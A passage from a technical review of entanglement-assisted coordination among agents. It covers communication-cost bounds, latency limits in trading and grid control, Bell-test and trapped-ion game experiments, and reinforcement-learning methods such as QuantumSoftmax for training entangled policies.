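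The analysis also assumes that a perfect Bell pair is always ready. With a Werner state of visibility $v$, the routers' choices are unrelated for a fraction $1-v$ of the pairs of jobs, and the routers split half of these regardless of job length. To keep $p$ at 0.2, they must then split fewer of the pairs where splitting matters. A rough calculation from the figures above suggests that most of the gain is lost at $v = 0.95$ and all of it at about $v = 0.94$, whereas the quantum advantage in the CHSH game lasts until $v$ falls to 0.707.

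### Entanglement kept from one step to the next

In the magic-square and routing tasks, the agents use fresh entangled pairs for every decision and measure each system only once. So do the routing policies that Gardiner and colleagues obtained by machine learning. Entanglement can be used more generally, because a measurement that extracts less information also does less damage and can leave some entanglement for later decisions.

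Suppose Alice measures her half of a Bell pair once, as in the CHSH game. Bob measures the other half and passes it on to Charlie. Bob and Charlie receive separate random questions, and each tries to win the game with Alice's single answer. If Bob makes the usual projective measurements, he reaches $S = 2\sqrt2$, but Charlie can reach only $\sqrt2$ at the same angles. Bob can instead use the weaker POVM with matrices $(I \pm G B_y)/2$, where $B_y$ is the usual measurement with outcomes $\pm1$ and $G$ is between 0 and 1. With the gentlest implementation of this POVM, the scores are

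$$S_{\text{Bob}} = 2\sqrt2\,G, \qquad S_{\text{Charlie}} = \sqrt2\,\big(1+\sqrt{1-G^2}\big).$$

At $G = 0.8$, both CHSH values are about 2.26, so Bob and Charlie each win about 78% of the time, more than shared randomness allows. However, a team playing two separate games can average an 80% win rate by using up the entangled pair in one game and relying on shared randomness in the other.

*Entangled systems are unbounded sources of nonlocal correlations* (2018) studies long sequences of measurements on one party's share of a state and finds no limit to the nonlocal correlations a single entangled system can supply. According to *Genuine Multipartite Nonlocality sharing under sequential measurement* (2025), researchers have since extended this idea to several observers on each side.

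An early measurement can make a state more useful. *Nonlocality in sequential correlation scenarios* (2013) describes "hidden nonlocality", in which shared randomness can reproduce the results of single projective measurements on a state but not the results of a sequence. A team might therefore measure its systems at one step partly to prepare them for a later one.

Nobody knows how much such strategies could improve performance on a sequential team task. According to Anantharam, a central question is which Dec-POMDPs have a quantum advantage, and a full answer should allow agents to measure the same systems repeatedly. Gardiner and colleagues know of no work on multi-round games in which the players share entanglement between rounds. They consider such games important for applications because real agents often have to coordinate decisions made at different times. They also ask whether entanglement,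 like shared randomness, could reduce the number of memory states an agent needs.

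## Communication delay and experiments with separated devices

So far we have assumed that the agents cannot communicate. In practice this assumption needs a justification, because Alice and Bob can win the CHSH game every time if she sends him a single bit. If that bit can arrive before Bob has to act, an ordinary wire helps them more than an entangled state does.

### One bit in place of a Bell pair

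Toner and Bacon (2003), in *The Communication Cost of Simulating Bell Correlations*, proved that one bit of communication can replace a Bell pair in any task where the agents would have made projective measurements. They used the singlet, the Bell state $(|01\rangle-|10\rangle)/\sqrt2$. If Alice measures her qubit along $u$ and Bob measures his along $w$, each gets $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the product of their outcomes averages $-u\cdot w$.

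In the protocol, Alice and Bob share two independent random directions, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the signs of $u\cdot\lambda_1$ and $u\cdot\lambda_2$.

1. Alice answers $-s_1$.
2. She sends Bob the bit $c = s_1s_2$.
3. Bob answers with the sign of $w\cdot(\lambda_1 + c\lambda_2)$.

To see why this works, let $\mu_i = s_i\lambda_i$, which is $\lambda_i$ turned round if necessary so that it points to Alice's side of the sphere. Then $\lambda_1 + c\lambda_2 = s_1(\mu_1+\mu_2)$, and the product of the two answers is minus the sign of $t_1+t_2$, where $t_i = w\cdot\mu_i$. Let $F$ be the distribution function of $t_1$ and $t_2$. Because $w\cdot\lambda_i$ is uniform between $-1$ and 1, $F(-t) = F(t) - t$, and so

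$$P(t_1+t_2>0) = \mathbb{E}\big[1-F(-t_1)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[1-F(t_1)+t_1\big] = \tfrac12 + \mathbb{E}[t_1] = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,u\cdot w.$$

The last step uses the same average as Werner's model, so the sign of $t_1+t_2$ averages $u\cdot w$ and the product of the answers averages $-u\cdot w$, as required.

Simulating less entangled states can take less communication. Renner and Quintino (2022) show in *The minimal communication cost for simulating entangled qubits* that a message with three possible values is enough for any state $\sqrt p\,|00\rangle+\sqrt{1-p}\,|11\rangle$ with $p\ge\tfrac12$, and that one bit is enough if $p$ is at least about 0.835. By their formula, Alice needs to send that bit in only 41% of rounds when $p=0.95$, whereas a Bell state requires a message in every round. It is an open question whether one bit is always enough when $p$ is strictly between $\tfrac12$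 and about 0.835.

Vértesi and Bene (2009), in *Lower bound on the communication cost of simulating bipartite quantum correlations*, proved that one bit of communication cannot reproduce the results of all measurements on two maximally entangled four-dimensional systems. But a team may need less communication to earn the reward than to reproduce all those results. For example, one bit is enough to win the magic square game, which uses an entangled state of this size.

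### When a message comes too late

Li and colleagues express the latency condition with two times. The decision window $T_{\text{loc}}$ runs from the moment an agent receives its observation to the moment it must act. The communication time $T_{\text{comm}}$ is the least time a message needs to reach the other agent. No message can help if

$$T_{\text{loc}} < T_{\text{comm}}.$$

Whether agents have time to share an observation before acting on it depends on how recent the observation is, not on how often they act. An agent that acts every microsecond on information that is one second old has had plenty of time to share it.

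The following table gives the orders of magnitude that Li and colleagues suggest for three applications. The last column shows how long the task itself stays the same.

| Application | Decision window | Communication time | Task stays the same for |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-frequency trading | 1–10 µs | Over 100 µs | 1–10 s |
| Power grid protection | 1–10 ms | 100 ms–1 s | Over 1 min |
| Network load balancing | 1–10 µs | 10 µs–10 ms | 10 ms–10 s |

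All three meet the condition, but for different reasons. Light covers 300 km in a millisecond, so a delay of several hundred milliseconds between two grid controllers comes mostly from data processing and security checks. A data centre is about 100 m across, which light crosses in a third of a microsecond. In such cases, a dedicated line that carries one urgent bit might remove the need for entanglement. The team would need a special optical link for the entangled photons anyway, so it should compare entanglement with the fastest classical link it could build, not with its existing network. The condition holds regardless of engineering only when the distance itself makes the message late.

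An obstacle may also prevent agents from communicating. *Quantum Telepathy* (Ding and Xu, 2026) gives the example of drones in an underwater cave whose walls block their signals. Entanglement is much harder to use in such cases because the same obstacle may block fresh entangled particles. The drones would have to carry stored entanglement and preserve it until they need it, and Ding and Xu do not expect suitable quantum memories in the near term. Where only a rule forbids communication, as in a card game, the organisers can change the rules to remove the quantum advantage.

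### The trading servers

High-frequency trading is the clearest case of a communication delay set by physics. Brandenburger and La Mura proposed an example with traders in New York and Shanghai, who should use different markets if they are selling the same asset and the same market if they are selling different assets. Ding and Jiang considered servers at the New York Stock Exchange and NASDAQ, which are only 56.3 km apart. A message between them takes at least 188 µs, the time light needs to travel that distance in a vacuum, but the servers may trade within a microsecond or so.

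Ding and Jiang call their hedging task a toy model. It shows that a trading problem can have the form of the CHSH game. But they had no market data from which to estimate how often the warning sign appears or how much a wrong decision costs, so the model does not show that anyone would earn money from it.

They did work out the hardware requirements. The simplest design puts a source of entangled photons midway between the servers, which measure the photons as they arrive. Existing sources are fast enough, producing millions of pairs per second, but optical fibre absorbs photons. A server that receives no photon must fall back on a fixed action, and the other server does not know it has done so. In any task with two agents and two observations each, entanglement can help only if each photon arrives and registers with probability above two thirds. Even with the best fibre and perfect detectors,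 each server must therefore be within about 10 km of the source. Over the 28 km needed here, only a third of the photons survive.

In many versions of the task, more than two thirds of the photons must arrive for entanglement to help. Suppose that each server sees the warning sign with probability 0.3, and that when only one sees it, opposite orders earn 0.7 and matching orders earn 0.3. Entanglement then helps only if more than about 94% of the photons arrive. At 95%, the expected reward is 0.792 with entanglement and 0.79 without it.

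Alternatively, the servers can store entanglement before they need it. Each server keeps a quantum memory, such as a trapped atom, and makes it emit a photon entangled with it. The two photons meet at a station in the middle, where a particular pattern of detector clicks shows that the two memories are entangled. Lost photons then slow the supply of entangled pairs but do not make any decisions worse, because both servers know which pairs are ready. Ding and Jiang estimate that an attempt takes about 230 µs and succeeds 5.5% of the time, so one pair of memories yields about 240 entangled pairs per second. A million decisions per second would take about 4,300 memories at each exchange. With fewer memories, the servers could use entanglement when they have it and a fixed rule the rest of the time.

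### When some of the agents can talk

With two agents, the advantage ends as soon as they have time to exchange observations. With three or more, there may be an intermediate period when only some of them can communicate. Ding, Ji and colleagues (2025) found in *Quantum Nonlocality under Latency Constraints* that a quantum advantage can appear during this period even if there was none before.

In their example, three players receive random bits $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$. The first two players must give the same answer. The third must give a different answer from theirs if $x_3 = 1$ and $x_1 \ne x_2$, and the same answer otherwise.

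Suppose first that nobody can communicate. When $x_3=1$, whether the first and third players should match depends on $x_2$, which neither has seen. Under a non-signalling policy, their answers have the same joint distribution for both values of $x_2$, so the two players are right at most half the time. Even if the team always wins when $x_3=0$, no non-signalling policy wins more than three quarters of the time overall. The rule "always answer 0" achieves this, so entanglement cannot help.

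If the first two players can talk to each other but not to the third, they can work out whether $x_1 \ne x_2$ and act as one player in the CHSH game, with the third as the other. They still win at most 75% of the time without entanglement, but can win 85.4% of the time with it. The obvious method takes two messages in sequence, because the second player sends its bit to the first, who then measures and sends back the outcome. Ding and colleagues show that a single simultaneous exchange is enough if the first two players jointly hold one half of the entangled state and send each other quantum systems.

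Communication can also remove the advantage of entanglement. If the three answers must add up to $x_1 \wedge x_2$ modulo 2, entanglement raises the win probability from 75% to 85.4% when the players cannot communicate. If the first two players can compare their bits, the team can win every time without entanglement.

The classical and entangled values thus depend on how long the players may wait. Ding and colleagues computed both values for a more complicated game with three players in a line, each a distance $d$ from the next. The speed of light is $c$.

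| Time allowed | Who can communicate | Shared randomness | Entanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than $d/c$ | Nobody | 0.6851 | 0.7488 |
| From $d/c$ to $2d/c$ | Neighbours | 0.7015 | At least 0.7628 |
| $2d/c$ or more | Everybody | 0.9015 | 0.9015 |

Entangled players who act immediately do better than classical players who wait to hear from their neighbours. But if the team has time to wait until every player has heard from all the others, it does better still and doesn't need entanglement.

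Ding and colleagues apply the same idea to trading. One instrument trades at two New York exchanges, and a related instrument trades in Chicago, about 1,200 km away. The two New York servers must make the same decision, and that decision must suit the one made in Chicago. If all three servers have to act within 0.2 ms, entanglement does not help. It helps when they have between about 0.2 and 4 ms, which is long enough for the New York servers to communicate with each other but too short for them to communicate with Chicago.

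### Finite time and imperfect pairs

An expected reward describes an endless series of rounds, but a real task may change after a few seconds. Li and colleagues therefore ask whether an entangled team can show a statistically significant advantage within the time $T_{\text{env}}$ for which the probabilities and rewards stay the same. If the classical value of a game is $\omega_C$, the chance that a team without entanglement wins at least $v$ of $m$ rounds is at most

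$$p(v,m) = \sum_{k=v}^{m}\binom{m}{k}\,\omega_C^k\,(1-\omega_C)^{m-k}.$$

This is the p-value. Li and colleagues set $v$ to the entangled team's expected number of wins and find the smallest $m$ that brings the p-value below a chosen level, such as 5%. Dividing this $m$ by $T_{\text{env}}$ gives the number of entangled pairs the team needs per second. For the CHSH game with good equipment, fewer than 100 rounds are enough. The number of rounds grows roughly with the inverse square of the advantage, so a task with a tenth of the advantage needs about a hundred times as many.

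(A team that only wants a better average does not have to pass this test, since its expected reward is higher from the first round. The test shows whether anyone could tell the improvement from luck before the task changes.)

The advantage also depends on the quality of the entangled pairs and the speed of the measurements. Li and colleagues combine the errors in the state and in both measurements into one number $\epsilon$, the fraction by which every correlation shrinks. In the CHSH game, the advantage survives as long as $\epsilon$ is below about 29%. Each agent must be able to set up and complete its measurement within the decision window.

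To meet all these conditions, Li and colleagues propose a network of ytterbium atoms in optical cavities. They are all affiliated with Nanofiber Quantum Technologies, a company that develops such hardware, and their performance figures are model projections, not measurements. For two sites joined by 50 km of fibre, with 250 atoms at each, they project about 7,900 entangled pairs per second, a decision time of 1 µs and an $\epsilon$ below 6.1%. Each attempt to entangle a pair would succeed only 0.8% of the time, and an atom would have to wait about 240 µs to learn the result, while other atoms used the fibre.

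These figures would be good enough for the CHSH game with equally likely observations, where an $\epsilon$ of 6.1% still leaves a win rate of 83%, but not for every version of the trading task. If each server sees the warning sign a third of the time, perfect entangled pairs raise the success rate only from 88.9% to 89.3%, and an $\epsilon$ of 1% is enough to cancel this gain. At 6.1%, the same measurements would succeed 86.9% of the time, so the servers would do better to follow a fixed rule without using entanglement.

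### Bell tests that leave no time for a message

In a Bell test, physicists use entangled particles to play many rounds of the CHSH game or a similar one. Two loopholes weakened the early tests. If the devices are close together or slow, a signal could pass between them during a round. And if many particles go undetected, the detected ones may not be representative. Closing both loopholes in the same experiment requires distant devices that measure quickly and detectors that miss few particles.

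Three experiments did this in 2015. Hensen and colleagues used electron spins in two diamonds 1.3 km apart. In each round, both sides picked a random question and finished measuring before a signal could arrive from the other side, which takes about 4.3 µs at the speed of light. Photons that met at a station between the diamonds signalled when the spins were entangled, so every round that began counted. The devices won 196 of 245 rounds, or 80%. By the formula above, players without entanglement would do at least this well about 4% of the time. Groups led by Shalm and Giustina used photons with very efficient detectors and collected far more rounds, so the chance of getting their results without entanglement was negligible.

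These three tests physically excluded communication at any speed up to that of light. They show that entanglement can coordinate separated devices when no message can pass between them, but none combined high speed with the distances between stock exchanges. Hensen and colleagues needed 220 hours for 245 rounds, about one per hour, whereas Li and colleagues' proposal requires thousands per second over a distance almost forty times as long. The photon tests were much faster, at about 100,000 rounds per second for Shalm's group and a million for Giustina's, but their devices were less than 200 m apart.

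### The odd-cycle game

Physicists have also begun to play games that look more like team tasks, such as the odd-cycle game. In this game, two players claim that they can colour a ring of $n$ points with two colours so that neighbours always differ, which is impossible when $n$ is odd. A referee asks each player for the colour of one point. Their answers must match if they are asked about the same point and differ if they are asked about neighbouring points.

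Every fixed rule fails on at least one of the $2n$ possible pairs of questions, by a parity argument like the one for CHSH. The classical value is therefore $1-1/(2n)$ if all pairs are equally likely, while entangled players can win with probability $\cos^2(\pi/4n)$. Both values approach 1 as the ring grows, so the players must make fewer errors to beat the classical value. The classical and entangled values are 83.3% and 93.3% with 3 points, and 97.4% and 99.8% with 19 points.

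In *Experimental Quantum Advantage in the Odd-Cycle Game*, Drmota, Main and colleagues (2024) played 101,000 rounds on rings of 3 to 27 points, using two entangled ions in separate traps. They clearly beat the classical limit on rings of up to 19 points, but errors in the apparatus eliminated the margin on larger rings. They also ran 134,000 rounds of a Bell test based on the game, in which the two sides chose their questions independently.

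The traps were about 2 m apart. Light crosses that distance in 7 nanoseconds, but even fast measurements on trapped ions take around a microsecond. The experiment therefore did not physically rule out communication, and its result depends on the assumption that the two sides sent no messages about their questions.

### The rendezvous game

In a rendezvous game, two players try to meet on a network without talking. *Quantum Nonlocal Games on Graph Ensembles* (Tucker, Weeks and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which the players do not know which network they are on. The network is either a triangle with sites 1 to 3 or a hexagon with sites 1 to 6, with equal probability. A referee puts each player on a random site, possibly the same one. Each player sees the number of its own site and knows which of the two paths leads to the higher-numbered neighbour. Both must then move one step at the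 same time, and they win if they end up on the same site or swap places.

The triangle shows why entanglement helps. Players on sites 1 and 2 must make the same choice to win. If both go to their lower-numbered neighbour, they swap places, which counts as a win, and if both go to the higher-numbered one, they meet on site 3. The same holds for players on sites 2 and 3, and for players who start on the same site. But players on sites 1 and 3 win only if they make different choices. No fixed rule lets the players meet all these conditions, and with the best one they win from seven of the nine pairs of starting positions.

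Over both networks, players using the best classical rule win with probability 0.5833. Under this rule, both players go to the lower-numbered neighbour, except on site 4, where they go to the higher one. With a Bell pair, each player measures at an angle that depends on its site and uses the outcome to choose its path. With the best angles that Tucker and colleagues found, the players win with probability 0.6086.

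Tucker and colleagues tested this strategy with two strontium ions in separate traps about 2 m apart. Each ion emitted a photon entangled with it, and a joint measurement on the two photons signalled that the ions were entangled. Lasers then rotated each ion's state by the angle for its player's site, and the result of measuring the ion determined the player's move. The players met with probability $0.5992 \pm 0.0008$, which is 20 standard errors above the classical limit and about 63% of the way from that limit to the ideal figure. They attribute the shortfall to errors in the entangled state. As in the odd-cycle experiment, the traps were too close together to rule out communication physically.

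### Why signposts helped

Tucker and colleagues then added signposts that show each player the numbers of the two neighbouring sites. The classical value stayed at 0.5833, but the entangled value rose to 0.6250, which increased entanglement's advantage by 65%.

Signposts help the quantum players when they are on sites 1 and 3. To meet on the triangle, one must choose its lower-numbered neighbour and the other its higher-numbered neighbour. On the hexagon, both must choose the lower-numbered neighbour, which is site 2. Without signposts, neither player can tell which network it is on, so each has to use one compromise angle for both. With signposts, they can tell, because site 1 has neighbours 2 and 3 on the triangle but 2 and 6 on the hexagon, and site 3 has neighbours 1 and 2 on the triangle but 2 and 4 on the hexagon. Each player can then use the best angle for that network. The classical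 players gain nothing from signposts because their rule was already the best possible on both networks.

In the rendezvous games that Tucker and colleagues examined, only quantum strategies can benefit from local information that players gain after they separate. Their conclusion does not hold in general. In the estimation problem of Deshpande and Kulkarni, more accurate observations also raise the classical reward, and perfect observations eliminate the quantum advantage. Extra information increases the advantage when it lets entangled agents choose better measurements but does not change what the best fixed rule can earn. In the rendezvous games, signposts do not increase the advantage on triangle or pentagon networks, because entangled players already do as well as possible without them.

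### Runs on one processor

Nobody has yet tested the signposts with separated devices. The experimental figure of 0.6147 comes from an IBM superconducting chip that held both players' qubits. On the same chip, an entangled strategy without signposts reached 0.5939.

Tucker and colleagues rightly call these runs simulations. They ran a circuit 20,000 times for each combination of measurement angles and stored the outcomes in a table. An ordinary computer then played the game by picking random starting positions and drawing outcomes from the table. No player had to act knowing only its own observation, and one control system set the angles for both qubits. The runs show that the chip produces roughly the probabilities quantum theory predicts, which an ordinary computer could also calculate for two qubits.

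This is still a useful test of the hardware. *Nonlocal Games as Cross-Platform Quantum Benchmarks* (2026) uses a graph-colouring game to compare four trapped-ion processors, with four qubits on each. The best one, at Duke University, won $98.2\% \pm 0.3\%$ of rounds. The classical limit is 97.7%, so the margin is about one and a half times the stated uncertainty. Both players' qubits were again in the same machine, so nothing physically prevented communication between them.

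## Learning entangled policies from experience

Every entangled policy described so far came from someone who knew how often each observation occurs and what each combination of actions earns. A real team may not know this. Traders, for example, can see whether a pair of orders made money without having a formula to predict it. Such a team can use reinforcement learning, which means trying policies, observing the rewards and adjusting.

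If the rules are known, it is better to use them than to learn from experience. *Efficiently Optimizing the Quantum Value of Bell Inequalities using Batched Gradient Descent* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) computes the expected reward exactly and follows its gradient from many random starting points. On one family of Bell inequalities, the older method of optimising one agent's measurements at a time could handle 12 observations and 12 actions per agent within five minutes, while the new method could handle 140 of each on a graphics processor. But the new method needs the reward for every combination of observations and actions.

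In *How to Teach AI to Play Bell Non-Local Games* (2019), Bharti and colleagues used reinforcement learning to find quantum strategies that violate various Bell inequalities. Gardiner and colleagues treat the referee as a black box that reports only whether the players have won. Let $\theta$ stand for all the numbers that training can adjust. Since $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, the gradient of the win probability is

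$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[V(a \mid o)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid o)\big].$$

The average on the right runs over rounds of play, so the players can estimate it by playing. They need to know whether they won each round and how the probability of their own answers depends on $\theta$, but not the rule $V$ or the distribution of questions. This method is called REINFORCE.

### QuantumSoftmax

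Each training step changes $\theta$ slightly, and the agents' measurements must still be valid POVMs afterwards. Gardiner and colleagues ensure this with QuantumSoftmax. It generalises the softmax function, which turns any real numbers $z_1, \dots, z_m$ into the probabilities $e^{z_j}/\sum_k e^{z_k}$. For each agent, a neural network takes the observation and produces one arbitrary complex matrix $Z_j$ per outcome. QuantumSoftmax then does the following:

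1. It averages each $Z_j$ with its conjugate transpose, so that the result has real eigenvalues.
2. It takes the matrix exponential of each average. The result, $R_j$, has only positive eigenvalues.
3. It adds up the exponentials to get $S = \sum_j R_j$ and returns $P_j = S^{-1/2} R_j S^{-1/2}$.

The matrices $P_j$ are positive, and they sum to $S^{-1/2} S S^{-1/2} = I$, so they form a POVM. As an example, take a qubit and two outcomes, with

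$$Z_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.693 & 0.4 \\ -0.4 & -0.693 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Z_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.693 \\ 0.693 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first step removes the entries $\pm 0.4$ from $Z_1$ and leaves $Z_2$ as it is. Because $0.693 \approx \ln 2$, the exponentials are

$$R_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1.25 & 0.75 \\ 0.75 & 1.25 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S = \begin{pmatrix} 3.25 & 0.75 \\ 0.75 & 1.75 \end{pmatrix}.$$

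The third step gives

$$P_1 \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.666 & -0.166 \\ -0.166 & 0.334 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P_2 \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.334 & 0.166 \\ 0.166 & 0.666 \end{pmatrix}.$$

On a qubit in state $|0\rangle$, this measurement gives the first outcome with probability 0.666. The measurement is noisy because the eigenvalues of $P_1$ are about 0.73 and 0.27, while those of a projection are 1 and 0. QuantumSoftmax never returns an exact projective measurement, because the matrices it returns always have positive eigenvalues, but it can come arbitrarily close. For example, if the two input matrices have diagonals $3, -3$ and $-3, 3$ and zeros elsewhere, the eigenvalues are 0.9975 and 0.0025.

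Every step is differentiable, so the gradient can pass through the measurement to the neural network. For the nonlocal games, a network also learns the shared state. It outputs a matrix $B$, and the state is $B^\dagger B$ divided by its trace, which is always a density matrix.

### Why training stops at classical policies

With this method alone, some training runs end at a policy that wins no more often than the best fixed rule. A theoretical result explains why training has difficulty moving away from such rules. Cerf and Ollivier (2026), in *The perturbative method for quantum correlations*, consider agents that each have a qubit, two observations and two actions. They start from a deterministic policy that no other deterministic policy beats and change the state and the measurements slightly.

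The first-order change in the reward is zero. The second-order change depends only on how the reward would change if some agents reversed some or all of their answers. Reversing answers gives another deterministic policy, which cannot be better than the best one, so the second-order change is never positive. Cerf and Ollivier conclude that the best deterministic policy is also a local optimum among qubit strategies. They argue that larger systems may therefore make learning easier, even when qubits are enough for the best policy.

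The criterion they prove assumes that the alternative rules are strictly worse. In the CHSH game they are not, since reversing all of both players' answers gives an equally good rule. Training can therefore escape, but only very slowly at first. Let the players share the state $\cos\eta\,|00\rangle + \sin\eta\,|11\rangle$ and measure $Z$ on question 0. On question 1, Alice measures $\cos\varepsilon\, Z + \sin\varepsilon\, X$ and Bob measures $\cos\varepsilon\, Z - \sin\varepsilon\, X$. With $\eta = \varepsilon = 0$, both always answer 0. In general,

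$$S = 2 - (1-\cos\varepsilon)^2 + \sin 2\eta\, \sin^2\varepsilon.$$

If $\eta$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 0.01, $S$ exceeds 2 by about two millionths. Gardiner and colleagues estimate each gradient from 512 rounds, over which the observed win rate typically varies by about two percentage points, so they couldn't detect an improvement this small.

Their remedy is entropy regularisation, which adds a bonus for unpredictable answers. Training then maximises

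$$J(\theta) + \alpha H(\theta), \qquad H(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid o)\big],$$

with $\alpha = 0.2$. A deterministic policy has no entropy, so in the CHSH game the best fixed rule scores 0.75. The best entangled policy has an entropy of about 1.11 and scores about $0.8536 + 0.2219 = 1.0755$. Even uniformly random answers score 0.777, so the bonus pushes training away from fixed rules.

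### Results on four games

Gardiner and colleagues tested the method on the CHSH game, the GHZ game and rendezvous games on two graphs, Tetra and Cube, where the players have one move to reach the same vertex. For each game, they trained 30 models with the entropy bonus and 30 without, from the same random starting points. Each run had 5,000 steps of 512 rounds. They scored each run by its best policy and reported only the lowest score in each set of 30, as a percentage of the largest possible quantum advantage.

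| Game | Classical value | Upper limit with entanglement | Worst run without bonus | Worst run with bonus | Win probability with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHSH | 0.75 | 0.8536 | 0% | 99.90% | 0.8534 |
| GHZ | 0.75 | 1 | 0% | 98.60% | 0.9965 |
| Tetra | 0.6250 | 0.6451 | 0% | 84.25% | 0.6419 |
| Cube | 0.3125 | 0.3225 | 0% | 40.88% | 0.3166 |

With the bonus, every run found a policy that beats shared randomness. Without it, at least one run in each game failed to, including 3 of the 30 runs in the CHSH game. The worst-run figures show that the bonus makes training more reliable, but they don't measure how good a typical run is.

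The shortfalls have different explanations. For the rendezvous games, the upper limits come from the hierarchy of semidefinite programmes, and there may be no entangled policy that reaches them. The Cube run could then be closer to the best policy than 40.88% suggests. In the GHZ game, a perfect policy exists, but with $\alpha = 0.2$ the combined score is highest at a win probability of 99.3%, because occasional losses add slightly more to the score through the entropy bonus than they remove in wins. That is 97.3% of the advantage, and keeping the best of 5,000 steps can yield a little more. Reducing the bonus towards the end of training would remove this effect.

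### A coordinator and local actors

REINFORCE is enough for single rounds. For tasks with many steps, Gardiner and colleagues adapt multi-agent proximal policy optimisation (MAPPO), a standard algorithm that trains a separate policy for each agent. An entangled policy doesn't split into separate policies, because the agents' actions are correlated. Gardiner and colleagues therefore use the advice form described earlier, which covers every entangled policy. A "coordinator" model represents the state and the measurements and draws the advice $x$ with probability $q(x \mid h)$. Each agent's local policy $\pi_i$, or "actor", then chooses an action based on the agent's own advice and history.

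At each time step, the program samples advice from $q$, each actor chooses an action, and the environment returns a reward. The program records the advice, observations and actions. A third model, the critic, estimates how much reward to expect. The difference between the outcome and this estimate is the advantage $A_t$ (unrelated to quantum advantage).

The probability of the recorded advice and actions is a product, so its logarithm is a sum and the gradient splits into separate terms for the coordinator and the actors. This leads to two objectives,

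$$L_{\text{coord}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \frac{q_\theta(x_t \mid h_t)}{q_{\theta_0}(x_t \mid h_t)} A_t\Big], \qquad L_{\text{act}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \sum_i \frac{\pi_{i,\theta}(a_{i,t} \mid x_{i,t}, h_{i,t})}{\pi_{i,\theta_0}(a_{i,t} \mid x_{i,t}, h_{i,t})} A_t\Big],$$

where $\theta_0$ are the parameters that produced the data. Raising these objectives makes advice and actions more likely if they turned out better than expected. As in ordinary MAPPO, the algorithm clips each ratio once it moves too far from 1, because the old data then says little about the new policy.

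Because the coordinator consists of a density matrix and local POVMs, training can produce only entangled policies. The same algorithm can train shared-randomness policies if all agents receive the same advice, drawn independently of their histories.

### Learning to route customers

Gardiner and colleagues applied this algorithm to the routing problem of Ferreira da Silva and Wehner, without using queueing theory to find the policies. Each pair of arriving customers is one time step, and the reward is the output of the background task, which they set to $t^2$ for an uninterrupted stretch of length $t$. The environment gives this reward in increments as a stretch grows, so the routers don't have to wait for it to end. Extending a stretch from 3 to 4 time units, for example, adds a reward of $16 - 9 = 7$. The customers' mean wait must stay below a limit, and a penalty increases automatically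 when the wait exceeds it.

They first trained eight models with a limit of 5.5 times the mean job length and kept the best. They then raised the limit in steps, starting each run from the previous result. For most levels of background output, the learned policies produced shorter waits than the best possible shared-randomness policy.

This confirms the advantage by a second method, but again only for routers that have no memory and so cannot take turns. Gardiner and colleagues note that their method would also work if the routers could see the queues or the time between arrivals, but they leave open whether an advantage would remain.

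The experiment also tests only part of the algorithm. The shared state was a fixed Bell state, and because each router has just two actions, the actors simply carried out the advice. Training changed only the coordinator's measurements.

### Learning with a fixed Bell state

In *Quantum Advantage in Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Dahia and Szabo (2026) give each agent a small quantum circuit with adjustable rotation angles. In the CHSH game, each player rotates its qubit by angles that depend on its question, measures it in the standard basis, and answers with the outcome. They compare classical agents, quantum circuits without entanglement, and circuits that start from each of the four Bell states, with ten runs each.

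The classical agents and the unentangled circuits levelled off at a win rate of about 0.75. With any of the Bell states, the win rate approached 0.854. Since the unentangled circuits did no better than the classical agents, the gain comes from entanglement and not from using a quantum circuit.

Dahia and Szabo attribute the whole advantage to rounds where both questions are 1, which they say classical players cannot resolve. However, a fixed rule can win all of these rounds if it loses on another pair of questions. The unentangled circuits won about 65% of them, probably because different runs settled on different rules.

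The entropy bonus made little difference in their experiments, probably because the entangled players cannot follow a deterministic policy. Each player measures half of a Bell state projectively, so each answer is a fair coin flip whatever the angles are. If all the angles are equal, the players effectively share one coin flip and win 75% of the time. Spacing the angles $\delta$ radians apart then raises $S$ to about $2 + 12\delta^2$. This second-order gain is much easier to find in training than the third-order gain available from a fixed rule.

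Dahia and Szabo also report that performance depends on which Bell state the agents share. In the CHSH game, the states $(|01\rangle \pm |10\rangle)/\sqrt2$ led to slower and more variable learning. The best achievable performance is nevertheless the same for every Bell state, because one agent can turn any of them into any other by rotating its own qubit. Tucker and colleagues accordingly call the Bell states interchangeable, provided the players adapt their strategy.

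The difference must therefore come from the training or from limits on the circuits. In this game, rotations of the kind Dahia and Szabo use can reach 0.854 from every Bell state, so the difference comes from the training, possibly because of where it starts. With no rotation, players who share $(|00\rangle \pm |11\rangle)/\sqrt2$ always agree and win 75% of the time, while players who share either of the other two Bell states always disagree and win 25%.

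### A navigation gain without entanglement

The other two environments have no known classical limit. In CoinGame, agents on a grid collect coins of their own colour, and an agent loses points when another takes its coin. With two agents, those using any of the four Bell states did better than those without entanglement. With four agents, one state helped and the other three gave results close to or below the unentangled result. The classical agents did better than all the quantum ones in both versions, so the results do not show a quantum advantage.

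In a navigation task, agents share a reward when any of them reaches a goal and receive a small penalty for collisions. Agents using quantum circuits that were not entangled with each other reached the goal in about 85% of episodes, compared with about 40% for classical agents. The entangled versions mostly failed, so the result is not evidence that entanglement helps agents coordinate. Dahia and Szabo attribute the higher success rate to representing the policy with a quantum circuit.

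Entanglement could not have raised the best possible reward in this task. Every agent observes the positions of all the agents and the goal, so they all have the same information. A shared deterministic rule can therefore match any joint policy.

Classical agents can probably also represent a good policy. Dahia and Szabo gave classical actors a quantum critic, which is used only in training, and these actors performed best of all. The gap therefore seems to come from how the agents were trained.

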